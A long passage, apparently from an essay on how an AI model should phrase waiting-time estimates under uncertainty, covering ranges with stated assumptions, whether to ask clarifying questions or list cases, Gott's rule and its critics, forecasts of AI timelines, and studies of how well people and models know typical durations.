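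During the design stage, 255 people imagined being patients and compared three ways of wording a wait. Of these, 59% found "between X and Y min" the most trustworthy, 24% chose "at least X min" and 17% chose "about X min". This need not conflict with Yaniv and Foster's finding that people prefer narrow estimates, because 10 to 30 minutes is narrow enough to help someone decide whether to go for a coffee.

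The hospital can give a range this narrow because it knows who is in the queue, though its records have gaps. For three-quarters of patients in a pilot in the children's section, laboratory tests appeared in the database only after they were completed, so families couldn't see them on the site while they waited. An assistant in an ordinary chat knows nothing about the queue unless the user describes it, so its honest range for the same scan would be wider.

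Forecasters also differ on where a range should begin and end. *Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging* describes an emergency department forecast by Sun and colleagues that ran from the median to the 90th percentile. Such a range is useful to someone worried about a long wait, but half of all patients are seen before it begins. For the refund on day 21, the same kind of range would be 14 to 129 days. Without an explanation, a user might assume that the refund could not arrive this week, although about a third of such refunds do.

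### Narrowing "2 to 129 days"

The refund is a hard test for this view, because its 80% range reflects the uncertainty but is nearly useless. A range that covers only the middle half of outcomes still runs from 5 to 48 days. That is too wide to show whether the money will arrive in time for next month's rent, and half the time it will arrive outside that range.

Defenders reply that the assistant should give a range with a stated assumption instead of the blended range. If it adds "provided the tax office hasn't pulled your return for review", the range narrows to between 1 and 23 days and the typical figure falls from 14 days to 7.

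The improvement comes from excluding slow refunds, which make up 42% of those still outstanding on day 21. If the user ignores the assumption or cannot check it, the range of 1 to 23 days will contain the true wait only 56% of the time. The same answer would be right 74% of the time on the day of filing but only 32% of the time on day 42, so the assumption needs more emphasis the longer the user has waited. From day 25, an outstanding refund is more likely to be under review than not, and the assistant should instead say "about two months, unless the return is being processed normally."

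An assumption is also more useful if the user can check it. "If you haven't had a letter about a review" is better than "if yours is a routine case", which doesn't help someone who doesn't know how the tax office sorts its cases. Even so, a letter may be late or lost. When the user can't check the assumption, the assistant should at least say how likely it is. On day 21, "a little more likely than not" would be accurate and fit OpenAI's preference for words over percentages.

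### How many assumptions fit in a short answer

A review, a paper return, missing bank details or a slow year at the tax office can each delay a refund. If an assistant listed every such condition, its answer would be accurate, but few users would finish reading it.

A long list of assumptions also makes the answer less likely to apply to the user. If a range depends on five independent assumptions, each 90% likely to be true, all five will hold for only about 59% of users. The other 41% will get a range based on at least one false assumption. Covering every combination of five yes-or-no facts would take 32 separate ranges.

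The assistant can choose which assumption to mention by multiplying the chance that each one is false by the number of days that would add. On day 21, a review has a 42% chance of happening and would raise the median by 55 days, so it scores 23. If missing bank details affected 5% of users and added 10 days, they would score 0.5. The assistant should mention the review and leave out the bank details, unless the user has said something that makes them more likely to be missing. If two assumptions score about equally high, one sentence may not be enough, and the assistant may do better to ask a question or give separate answers.

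The cancer trial suggests that people can cope with several ranges. Only 9% of family members found the three scenarios too complicated. But a doctor explained the scenarios to them, they had a printed summary to take home, and all three scenarios rested on the same assumption, that the patient resembled the group behind the estimate. A condition about a review is also more useful to someone waiting for a refund than a best case defined by percentiles, because only the condition indicates how to find out whether it applies.

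Sometimes the most important assumption is that the event will happen at all, as with the parcels in the earlier example. If a parcel hasn't arrived after a week, "within the next week, if it isn't lost" is a better answer than any range in days. After two weeks, the useful advice is to claim a refund.

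## The case for asking first or answering case by case

An answer that depends on an assumption helps only the users for whom the assumption is true. If the assistant answers on day 21 with "about a week, provided the tax office hasn't pulled your return for review", a user whose return is under review learns that the estimate doesn't apply, but not how long to expect to wait.

The assistant could instead ask whether there is a review before answering, or give a separate answer for each case: "About a week if it's being processed normally, about two months if it's under review." Both approaches rely on the user knowing something that the assistant doesn't. Asking requires an extra turn from the user, while separate answers add some reading. OpenAI's preference for answering before asking is a reason to give separate answers.

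### What it is worth to know the case

If the remaining time is exponential with a mean of μ days and the assistant quotes a figure of a days, the average miss is

a − μ + 2μ × e^(−a/μ)

The best single estimate on day 21 is the median, 14 days. It is off by an average of 9 days for routine refunds (μ = 10) and 78 days for refunds under review (μ = 90). An assistant that knew which kind of refund it was would give the median for that kind, 7 days if routine or 62 days if under review. Those estimates are off by an average of 7 and 62 days, because the formula for average error reduces to the median when a is the median.

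| Refund | Average miss when quoting 14 days | Average miss when quoting the median for that case | Days saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine (58%) | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Under review (42%) | 78 | 62 | 16 |
| All outstanding | 38 | 30 | 8 |

Knowing the case therefore removes about a fifth of the error. The other 30 days remain because reviews vary so much in length.

The saving also depends on how long the user has waited. On the day of filing, it would be only about 2 days, even if the user could already know which kind of refund theirs would be, because nine in ten are routine. It peaks at about 9 days around day 30, when the refund could easily be either kind, and falls below 7 days by day 42, when a review is almost certain.

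Knowing the case matters more to someone for whom a late refund would be a serious problem. If each day late is nine times as bad as each day early, an assistant that knew the case would quote 23 or 207 days, depending on the case, instead of 129. The average error, with each late day counted as nine early days, would fall from 175 days to 100, a 43% reduction, compared with 20% when early and late days count equally.

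### When a question is worth asking

Error in days is a proxy for what the user cares about, which is usually a decision. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the best outcome the assistant can expect after hearing the reply, minus the best it can expect now. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, subtract a fixed penalty for each question. Their assistant asks the question with the highest net value, or answers at once if no question's value exceeds the penalty. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) similarly uses expected regret to describe how people choose between acting and asking.

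Suppose the user's rent is due in 30 days, a loan to cover it costs $30 in fees, and paying late costs $100. On day 21, the chance that the refund will arrive too late is 33%. Going without the loan would cost $33 on average, slightly more than the fees, so the user should borrow. If the user knows that the return is routine, the chance falls to 5% and they can skip the loan. If they know it is under review, the chance rises to 72% and they should take it. Knowing which case applies lowers the average cost from $30 to about $15, and telling the assistant takes the user only a few seconds. If the rent is due tomorrow, the refund will almost certainly be late in either case, so the user should borrow whatever the reply, and asking saves nothing.

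Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor reason to ask. Some systems choose the question whose answer removes the most uncertainty, measured in bits. Suppose half of all users have banks that take a day longer to post a deposit. Asking which bank they use yields one bit of information, while asking about a review yields 0.98. But knowing the bank would improve the estimate by less than ten minutes on average, while knowing about the review would improve it by 8 days. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) rejects information gain as a guide for this reason, and because it ignores the burden of asking.

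When a question and a set of separate answers would help equally, the cheaper one is better. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put a price α on each question and a price β on each word of the final answer. If every further case adds w words, listing n cases is cheaper than asking as long as

β × w × (n − 1) < α

If a user minds a question as much as 40 extra words, and each case takes ten words, a list of up to four cases bothers the user no more than a question does. How much a user minds each depends on the setting. A driver listening to a voice assistant can't easily take in a long answer and may prefer a question.

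### How recent systems decide

REVOIR, a system built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, estimates the value of asking a clarifying question separately for each request. A language model proposes several interpretations of the request and gives each a weight. For each interpretation, it simulates how a user who meant that would reply to a possible question, then scores the answer it would give after that reply. REVOIR asks only if the expected score, minus a penalty for the exchange, is higher than the score for acting immediately.

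In one test, a simulated household assistant had to prepare meals for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions in this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat a policy of always asking by about 6 percentage points. On ambiguous factual questions, methods aimed at minimizing uncertainty gave answers almost as good as REVOIR's, but with one of the models tested they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

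REVOIR asked less when simulated users could correct a wrong answer afterwards. This supports answering first and stating the assumption, at least when a mistaken answer does no damage before the user can correct it. For example, a user who is told "about a week, unless it's under review" can reply that it is under review.

Berant and colleagues train a model to respond to prices in its instructions. One model plays a user with a hidden meaning in mind, and another plays the assistant, which can answer, give several answers, or ask one question first. The assistant's reward is

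accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the final answer)

where accuracy is the overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100. The researchers run many such conversations at different prices, find the sequence of actions with the highest average reward for each question, and train the assistant on the best examples of it.

They tested Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, on general-knowledge questions and on questions about financial documents. One ambiguous question is how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could refer to the men's or women's team. The table gives the average reward on ambiguous questions across all the prices.

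| Policy | General knowledge | Financial documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model, told to weigh the prices step by step | −20 | 33 |
| Always answer directly | 1 | 42 |
| Always ask, then answer | −10 | 45 |
| Always give several answers | −46 | −21 |
| Trained model | 7 | 54 |

Always asking beat always answering on the financial documents but lost to it on general knowledge, so neither is a safe rule. Giving several answers did poorly partly because of the penalty per word. At the highest penalty, 5 points per word, a twenty-word answer loses 100 points, as much as a perfect answer earns. Simply telling a stronger model the penalties did not work well either. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked questions more often when the penalty for asking was highest (50% of conversations) than when there was none (24%).

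Choosing a good question is a separate skill from deciding whether to ask. M R and colleagues took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to recover them by questioning a simulated user. When allowed one question per hidden detail, the model recovered 78.2% of them, compared with 27.7% before training. Training made almost no difference when the model could not ask questions, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

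The researchers then asked 76 people to recreate a picture by describing it and answering the model's questions for as long as they liked. With the trained model, people answered 2.81 questions per picture instead of 4.90, finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, and produced final images closer to the target than with the untrained model. But the trained model's questions were each about 21 words longer, and people's replies were each about 17 words longer, so the number of questions doesn't fully measure effort.

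Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, train a model to answer without first asking a clarifying question. The model lists up to five interpretations, each with the answer that follows from it. For an ambiguous question, the reward is the share of valid answers that the list covers. For a clear question, it is the share of listed answers that are correct, which discourages padding. The training data needs to include only the valid answers, not examples of good clarifying questions or interpretations.

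Saparina and Lapata's 4-billion-parameter model listed every valid answer to ambiguous questions about a passage of text 61% of the time. The same model did so 46% of the time with instructions alone, and a model nearly sixty times larger did so 50% of the time. The trained model's lists scored 83.0 for similarity to the correct answers, compared with 75.1 for a model trained to ask clarifying questions. The two systems started from different base models, so this is only moderate evidence that listing works better than asking.

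The model also listed cases that didn't exist. On questions with one meaning, only 41% of its answers were correct. An assistant with the same habit would answer a simple question about a sprained ankle with recovery times for fractures and torn ligaments.

### How often models ask without special training

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that language models often recognize that a question is ambiguous when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answer such questions directly. Giving the models retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask for clarification.

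Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and write long reports with citations. They took complete research questions and removed the scope (such as the time, place or population), the precise technical terms, and the user's stated preferences. They then scored each report against what the complete question asked for. The table covers questions from ResearchQA, one of their three collections, with all of this information removed.

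| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Noticed nothing | Change in score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | −63% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | −65% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | −60% |

In the other two collections, scores fell by 26% to 53%. Agents stated assumptions more often in one of them, where DR Tulu did so 51% of the time, but no agent asked in more than 13% of cases. DR Tulu does not support follow-up messages, which may partly explain why it almost never asks. GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's latest model, so newer agents may do better.

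The citations remained about as accurate as before, but the agents' reports answered a somewhat different question. An assistant might similarly give a correct average refund time to someone whose refund is far from average. Scope is the part of a query most like a reference class, and removing it alone lowered ResearchQA scores by 19% to 24%. When a question about a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery no longer mentioned the surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

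In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that had noticed no gap. This appears to count against stating an assumption and carrying on, but the questions in the first group may have been harder, since Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice a gap mainly when it is serious. The scores also give no credit for stating an assumption that the reader could then correct.

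Agents can do much better when forced to ask. On the ambiguous search tasks in *InteractComp* (2025), the best of 17 models was right 14% of the time, against 72% when it had the complete context, and forcing the models to interact with the user raised accuracy greatly. But a general instruction to ask may not be enough. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models with such prompts either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

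### Unclear meaning and unknown facts

Nearly all of these studies test whether a model can find out what somebody means. The person asking about Louisville knows which team they have in mind. "How long until my refund arrives?" can be unclear in the same way if the refund might come from a shop or the tax office, and the user can easily say which. But a user who has made clear that they mean their tax refund may not know whether their return is under review, and the assistant can't learn that by asking them to clarify the question.

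Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, separate ambiguity in a question from gaps in a model's knowledge. They suggest that a model should respond to ambiguity by asking or declining to answer, and to gaps in its knowledge by hedging or looking things up. The refund case fits neither description well, because an assistant could understand the question and know exactly how long reviews take without knowing whether this return is under review. Even ordinary ambiguity is hard to detect. Given one ambiguous question and one clear one, the best method that Nahum and colleagues tested would rate the ambiguous one as more ambiguous about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

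Nguyen-Hien and colleagues and Berant and colleagues both tell their simulated users the true meaning of each request, so these users can always answer a clarifying question. The people who recreated pictures for M R and colleagues could look at the picture throughout. Someone waiting for a refund can't see what the tax office is doing, so asking them a question about the wait will often help less than these experiments suggest.

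Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, tested something closer to the refund problem. They withheld facts from problems in logic, mathematics, biology and medicine, and let the model request them one at a time. In the medical problems, the model had to ask for symptoms and test results before it could apply a diagnostic guideline correctly. Models recognized that facts were missing but underestimated how many. On logic problems with two missing facts, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high, and across the tests they often stopped asking too soon. An assistant that does this might ask about a review and never find out that the user filed on paper. Here too, though, a program held the missing facts and supplied them on request.

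### When the user can't say

In the refund example, asking helps less when the user's knowledge is incomplete. Suppose the assistant asks whether the user has had a letter about a review, and the tax office has so far written to only half of the people under review. Someone without a letter then still has a 26% chance of being under review, and asking reduces the error by a little under 4 days instead of 8. If the tax office has written to 80% of them, asking reduces the error by about 6 days. An imperfect answer is still useful, as long as the assistant doesn't treat "no letter" as proof that there is no review.

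Giving a separate answer for each case works better than asking first when users don't know which case applies to them. They learn right away that the wait is likely to be either about a week or about two months. If the assistant only asks a question, they learn nothing until the second reply, which will have to be the same two-part answer. For the refund, it therefore makes sense to give both figures first and ask about the letter only if the user wants a closer estimate.

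People don't always ask each other either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined dialogues between people working on a shared task and found that listeners seldom asked about ambiguous wording. They usually acted on what they assumed the speaker meant, which sometimes led to wasted steps.

Clarifying questions can also make people too trusting. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. Half of them answered two such questions before receiving a recommendation. This group felt better understood and was more satisfied, but spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement. They were especially likely to accept an error about something a question had covered.

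A user who has just confirmed that their return is under review might take "about two months" as a forecast for their own case. That figure is only the median for all returns under review, so an assistant that asks a question first should still give a range once the user answers.

Separate answers have the opposite weakness, because a long list makes the main point hard to find. Saparina and Lapata stop at five interpretations and suggest that asking a clarifying question may be better when there are more. An assistant can often shorten the list by merging cases that the user can't tell apart or that lead to similar waits. A tax refund can be late because of a review, a missing form or a mismatch in the user's records, and the user may not know which. But they probably know whether the tax office has contacted them, so "about a week if you've heard nothing, probably a couple of months if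 they've written to you" could cover all three in one sentence, if the waits are similar and the letters usually arrive.

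## What to say when no reference class fits

Some events have no useful class of past cases. If a user asks how long until people live on Mars, the assistant has no earlier settlements to count. The same problem arises, to a lesser degree, when a user has applied to a visa scheme in its first month. One view is that the assistant should not give a figure in such cases. At the other extreme, it could use a formula that calculates a range from the elapsed time alone.

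### The case for naming no figure

The best-known argument against such figures comes from the debate over whether AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways. An inductive estimate counts past cases, as a car insurer does with accidents among similar drivers. A deductive estimate follows from a theory of how the thing works. For example, Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a suspect at two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel. A subjective estimate rests on the forecaster's judgement.

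Extinction by AI has no past cases and no reliable theory. On this argument, judgement can't replace them, because a good hunch also has to draw on past cases or a theory, and calling it judgement only excuses the forecaster from explaining it. Forecasters' hunches also differ widely. In a months-long tournament in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, gave figures at least 100 times smaller.

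Track records can't show who is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the better one to have a 95% chance of being ahead.

An assistant that answers "2060" to the Mars question has the same trouble justifying its number, and the user may well assume that it calculated the date. But Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using such forecasts in public policy, where a government has to justify the burdens it imposes on people. They accept that forecasts may help private decision makers, a group that includes most people who ask an assistant questions.

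Forecasters reply that an answer without a number is still a guess. A user who hears "not for a long time" may think of ten years or a hundred, and will plan accordingly. A rough probability at least shows the user what the speaker means, and changes in it are informative. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. News reports from the same weeks said both that an invasion probably wouldn't happen and that it was a distinct possibility.

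Numbers can also be scored. The hundred million forecasts are a problem for very small probabilities, but "even odds by 2030" is in the middle of the scale, where a bad forecaster can be identified after far fewer forecasts. The objection still holds in one respect, which is that skill in one subject may not carry over to another. A good record of predicting elections doesn't earn someone trust when they predict that aliens will land within a year.

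### Lower and upper probabilities

A middle course is to give two numbers, with the gap between them showing how much is unknown. Lohn (2026) explains this with a die in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. You have seen three of the die's six sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, because one side has a star, and at most 4/6, because the three unseen sides might all have one. Lohn calls the lower figure *Belief* and the upper figure *Plausibility*. A single estimate, such as 1/3 based on the sides you have seen, would hide the fact that half the die is unknown.

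The same arithmetic works for the new visa scheme. Suppose ten people in an online group have applied. Three had an answer within a month, two waited longer, and five haven't reported back. The share who had an answer within a month is between 30% and 80%. The single figure would be 60%, assuming the five who haven't reported back fared like the others. An assistant could say, "At least three of the ten heard within a month, and possibly as many as eight."

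The method is harder to use when the evidence consists of opinions. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they don't know about the rest, combining their views gives a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%. If they instead put the remaining 85% and 80% on the catastrophe not happening, a standard rule gives about 4% for both Belief and Plausibility. A second rule, which treats disagreement between the experts as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that this variety is a serious shortcoming, and warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always bounds on the probability when the evidence conflicts.

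Lohn advises asking not only for a probability but also how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong it is that it won't. An assistant can answer both of these questions about evidence in words. With no evidence either way, the lower bound on the probability is 0% and the upper bound is 100%. Giving that range is honest but doesn't help someone who has to plan.

### Gott's rule

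J. Richard Gott, the astrophysicist whose rule Caves criticizes, thinks one can do better than that knowing only the elapsed time. Gott (1997), in *A grim reckoning*, recalls visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Nothing tied his visit to the Wall's beginning or end, so he reasoned that there was a 50% chance he was seeing it in the middle half of its life. In that case it would last for another third to three times its present age, or between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

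The general rule takes one more step. Let r be the fraction of the process that is already over. Then

remaining time = elapsed time × (1 − r) / r

If the moment of observation is random, the fraction of the total wait that has already passed, r, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so there is a 95% chance that it lies between 1/40 and 39/40. The remaining time is 39 times the elapsed time at r = 1/40 and 1/39 of it at r = 39/40. For a refund that has been outstanding for 21 days, the 95% range is therefore about half a day to 819 more days. The 80% range is a ninth of the elapsed time to nine times it, or about 2 to 189 more days, and the median is another 21 days.

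Under the rule, the chance that something lasts at least Y times as long again is 1/(1 + Y), however long it has already lasted. Only the power law with index 1 has that property, so the rule gives the caller on hold the same answers as that distribution did.

People often call this pattern the *Lindy effect*, after a New York delicatessen where comedians discussed how long shows would run. In its popular form, a book that has been in print for forty years can expect forty more. Those forty years are the median remaining time if the tail index is 1, where the mean is infinite, but they are the mean if the index is 2, where the median is about 17 years. Gott's rule gives the median version, and it is supposed to hold without any data on how long books stay in print.

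### Where the rule goes wrong

Caves objects that the rule ignores *time scales*, the typical durations that people know for most processes. In Caves's example, the rule gives a woman at her fiftieth birthday party an even chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. Refunds have a time scale too. The table compares the rule with the invented refund figures from earlier, in which routine refunds average 10 days and reviewed ones 90.

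| Days already waited | Gott's rule: median left | Gott's rule: 80% range | Refund figures: median left | Refund figures: 80% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 day | 3 hours to 9 days | 8 days | 1 to 35 days |
| 21 | 21 days | 2 to 189 days | 14 days | 2 to 129 days |
| 42 | 42 days | 5 to 378 days | 45 days | 4 to 190 days |
| 200 | 200 days | 22 to 1,800 days | 62 days | 9 to 207 days |

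The rule works surprisingly well between three and six weeks into a wait, because the time already waited happens to be roughly as long as the waits themselves. On day 1 it greatly underestimates the remaining wait, giving a 10% chance of more than 9 further days when the true chance is 46%. By day 200 it greatly overestimates the remaining wait.

According to Caves, the rule goes wrong when the observer learns how long the process has already lasted. Before then, a process met at random does have an even chance of being in its first half. Afterward, the rule has the same flaw as Ord's guesser, whose estimates were well calibrated overall but absurd for ten-year-olds and eighty-year-olds.

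Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked the six that were over ten years old. By Gott's rule, each had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet $1,000 on each dog that it wouldn't, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Anyone who believed the rule should have expected to win $3,000 by taking all six bets. Gott declined, saying that the bet was biased and that he didn't bet anyway (Physics World, *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet*, 2000). By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves reports that he would have won every bet.

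Gott replies that the rule was meant for a dog picked at random, and that the oldest dogs are special by definition. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), he expected the 95% range to be right for at least 22 of the 24 dogs. He had also tested the rule on the 313 heads of state and government in power on 27 May 1993. The range was right for 295 and wrong for 17, and one was still in office. Of 44 New York shows running that day, 40 had closed, all within the range.

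These results are weaker evidence for the rule than they seem, because in any large group of processes observed at a random moment, about 95% will be in the middle 95% of their lives, whether or not the rule works for a leader who took office last week. A better test would score new leaders and long-serving ones separately. Gott himself says that for human lifespans the rule succeeds most often with the middle-aged and less often with the very young and very old. The refund table shows the same pattern.

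Gott doesn't claim that the rule beats real data. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the rule predicted that he would serve between 3 and 4,953 more. Using the terms of earlier presidents narrowed the range to between 72 and 4,295 days, and adding the constitutional limits and the chances of death, resignation and re-election narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796. He served 2,795 more days. Gott compares the rule to a crude telescope that finds the right patch of sky before a better one narrows it down.

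Caves and Gott disagree less than the bet suggests. Caves calls the rule the "best bet" when nobody can identify a time scale, and *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything* (Glanz, 2000) reports Gott saying that it may be the best estimate when prior information is weak. They disagree about how often people know so little. Gott says he uses the rule because he doesn't know the scale, even if there is one. Caves thinks people nearly always know something about it, especially for human institutions.

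Philosophers disagree about the remaining cases. Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds two, one that has been erupting for minutes and one for years. They think the visitor should expect the second to go on longer. Elliott Sober would make no prediction, and says that someone without data should go and get some. Monton and Kierland reply that data may be out of reach, and that a guess is permissible in the meantime. *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (Monton and Roush, 2001) had criticized Gott, but Monton added a note in 2005 saying he now thought Gott mostly right in the absence of other information.

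Sober's advice is usually better for an assistant, because an assistant can often look up a typical duration within seconds. Gott's rule also assumes that the user asks at a random moment. Gott would not use it at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. Similarly, someone who asks about a tax refund on day 21 may be asking because the tax office said it would take 21 days.

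### How long until AI outperforms professionals?

Users ask assistants how long it will be until AI outperforms professionals at most work. Gott's rule is useless here because it estimates the remaining wait from the time already waited, and nobody can say when the wait began. The median remaining wait is 70 years if the count starts in 1956, when the field of AI got its name, but 4 years if it starts with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

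*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports forecasts of when AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The superforecasters put the chance of it happening this century at 80%, and the experts gave a similar figure. The superforecasters' chance by 2047 is therefore about 40%, so "2047" on its own would overstate how soon they expect it. "Most work" is a lower bar than every such occupation, though, so AI should clear it earlier.

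Forecasters have also brought their dates much closer in recent years. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord notes that the average Metaculus forecast for artificial general intelligence (roughly human-level AI) fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave timelines about 30% shorter than those surveyed in 2022. A timeline of 10 to 20 years, considered short before ChatGPT, is now considered long. These shifts are a reason to take earlier dates seriously, though they don't show that the newer forecasts are right.

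Individual forecasters are very unsure as well. Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He also describes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent believer in short timelines, for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its median is 2030, but its 80% range runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord thinks most people would hear "4 years" as "between 3 and 5", and that "no idea when" would be a better summary. Forecasts also move in both directions. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026*, Kokotajlo and a colleague pushed their dates back during 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026.

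An assistant could responsibly report the range of forecasts and who made them: "Nobody knows. Panels asked in spring 2026 gave dates around 2050 for a demanding version of this, with about a one-in-five chance that it won't happen this century. Some well-informed people expect it by about 2030, and average forecasts have moved much earlier over the past few years." It shouldn't average these dates, because the forecasters were answering different questions.

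### An answer without a date

When even a spread like that is missing, an assistant can still describe what would have to happen first. Gott did this for a Mars colony in a 2007 paper. He estimated that a self-supporting colony of eight people would need about 500 tons of equipment on the surface. The rocket NASA was then planning could deliver about 27 tons per launch, so the colony would take 19 launches. With 11 years to develop the rocket and four launches every two years, the last load would leave about two decades after the decision to go.

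Bigger rockets would shorten that time, and nobody knows when anyone will decide to go. But the steps give the user a minimum and show what to watch for. Regular cargo landings on Mars would be much stronger evidence of progress than another announced date.

Forecasts of smaller steps can serve the same purpose for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when models would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. If models reach that level well before those dates, the same panels' forecasts of when AI will outperform professionals are probably too late as well.

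The applicant to the new visa scheme can use this kind of answer straight away. If the scheme requires document checks and fingerprints before a decision, the assistant can say so and add that a fingerprint appointment would show that the case is moving. If the office has published a deadline, the assistant can give it so that the applicant knows when to start asking about a delay.

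## Whether models know how long things take

A numerical answer can be no better than the distribution it comes from. If a model's training has led it to expect tax reviews to take about two weeks, but they really take two months, then a single figure, a range and a separate answer for each case will all mislead the user, however well they are worded. Researchers can't read these distributions from a model's weights, so they infer them from the estimates the model gives. Psychologists had the same problem with people, and one of their methods can also be used on models.

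### How well people guess

Griffiths and Tenenbaum compared people with their ideal guesser by giving questionnaires to two groups of undergraduates, one of 208 and one of 142. Each student answered five questions, and the two groups together covered nine quantities: life spans, lengths of marriages, pharaohs' reigns, terms in the House of Representatives, film lengths, film takings, poem lengths, cake baking times and time on hold. One question described a cake that had been in the oven for 35 minutes and asked for its total baking time. Other students got the same question with 10, 20, 50 or 70 minutes.

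For each elapsed time, the researchers compared the students' median answer with the ideal guesser's, which they calculated from records such as those of 5,302 films and 2,150 members of Congress. They could not tell the two apart for life spans, film lengths, film takings, poem lengths or terms in Congress. The students also came close for cakes, whose baking times follow no simple curve.

The participants did worse at predicting how long pharaohs would reign. They correctly added a roughly constant number of years to the time already reigned, but they added too many. When the researchers asked 35 undergraduates how long a pharaoh typically reigned, the median answer was 30 years, about twice the true figure. Someone who assumes a typical reign of 30 years would predict about 12 more years for a pharaoh who has reigned for 11, while a prediction based on the real records would be between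 six and seven. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suspect that the students were thinking of modern monarchs and did not allow enough for the shorter lives of ancient Egyptians. An assistant could make the same mistake with a new visa scheme if it assumes that processing times will have both the same shape of distribution and the same scale as under an older scheme.

The researchers couldn't analyze the answers about marriages, because 52% of the students said the marriage would last "forever". That is about the share of marriages that don't end in divorce, but it leaves no median in years to compare. Lost parcels cause the same problem. The true distribution of time on hold is disputed, so the researchers looked for the prior that best explained the students' answers. The best fit was a power law under which callers should expect to wait another third of the time they have already spent. A caller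 at minute 3 would expect one more minute, and a caller at minute 23 about eight.

The close fits somewhat overstate the students' skill, because the questions asked for totals. By the researchers' figures, a 96-year-old should live to about 101. A guess of 107 is only 6% too high as a total, but it roughly doubles the remaining time, which is what a "how long until" question asks for.

### What one person knows

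Each of those medians pools the answers of about 25 to 40 students, and no student answered more than one question of each kind. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei objected in 2008 that medians like these could look expert even if every student knew almost nothing. They proposed that a person remembers only two cases, such as the ages at which two relatives died, and answers with the smallest one that is still possible. Asked at what age a fifty-year-old will die, someone who remembers deaths at 70 and 89 says 70. Someone who remembers deaths at 14 and 36 can't use either, so they add a fixed percentage to fifty. A simulated crowd of such people reproduced the 2006 results more precisely than the ideal guesser did.

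Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, tested the two accounts by asking each person a chain of questions. Someone who predicted that a man would live to 80 might later be asked about a man whose age the researchers had drawn at random between 0 and 80. A person who remembered only two cases would soon give the smaller one as an answer, and would then repeat it because every later question would start below it. A person who knew the whole distribution would keep giving varied answers, which over many rounds would reproduce the distribution.

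The results contradicted the two-case account and matched the ideal guesser. Griffiths was an author of both studies, so this is not independent confirmation. But the two accounts predicted such different results that the test could easily have supported the two-case account instead.

The objection is weaker for an assistant. A model learns from the writing of millions of people, so it could have their combined knowledge even if each knew of only a case or two.

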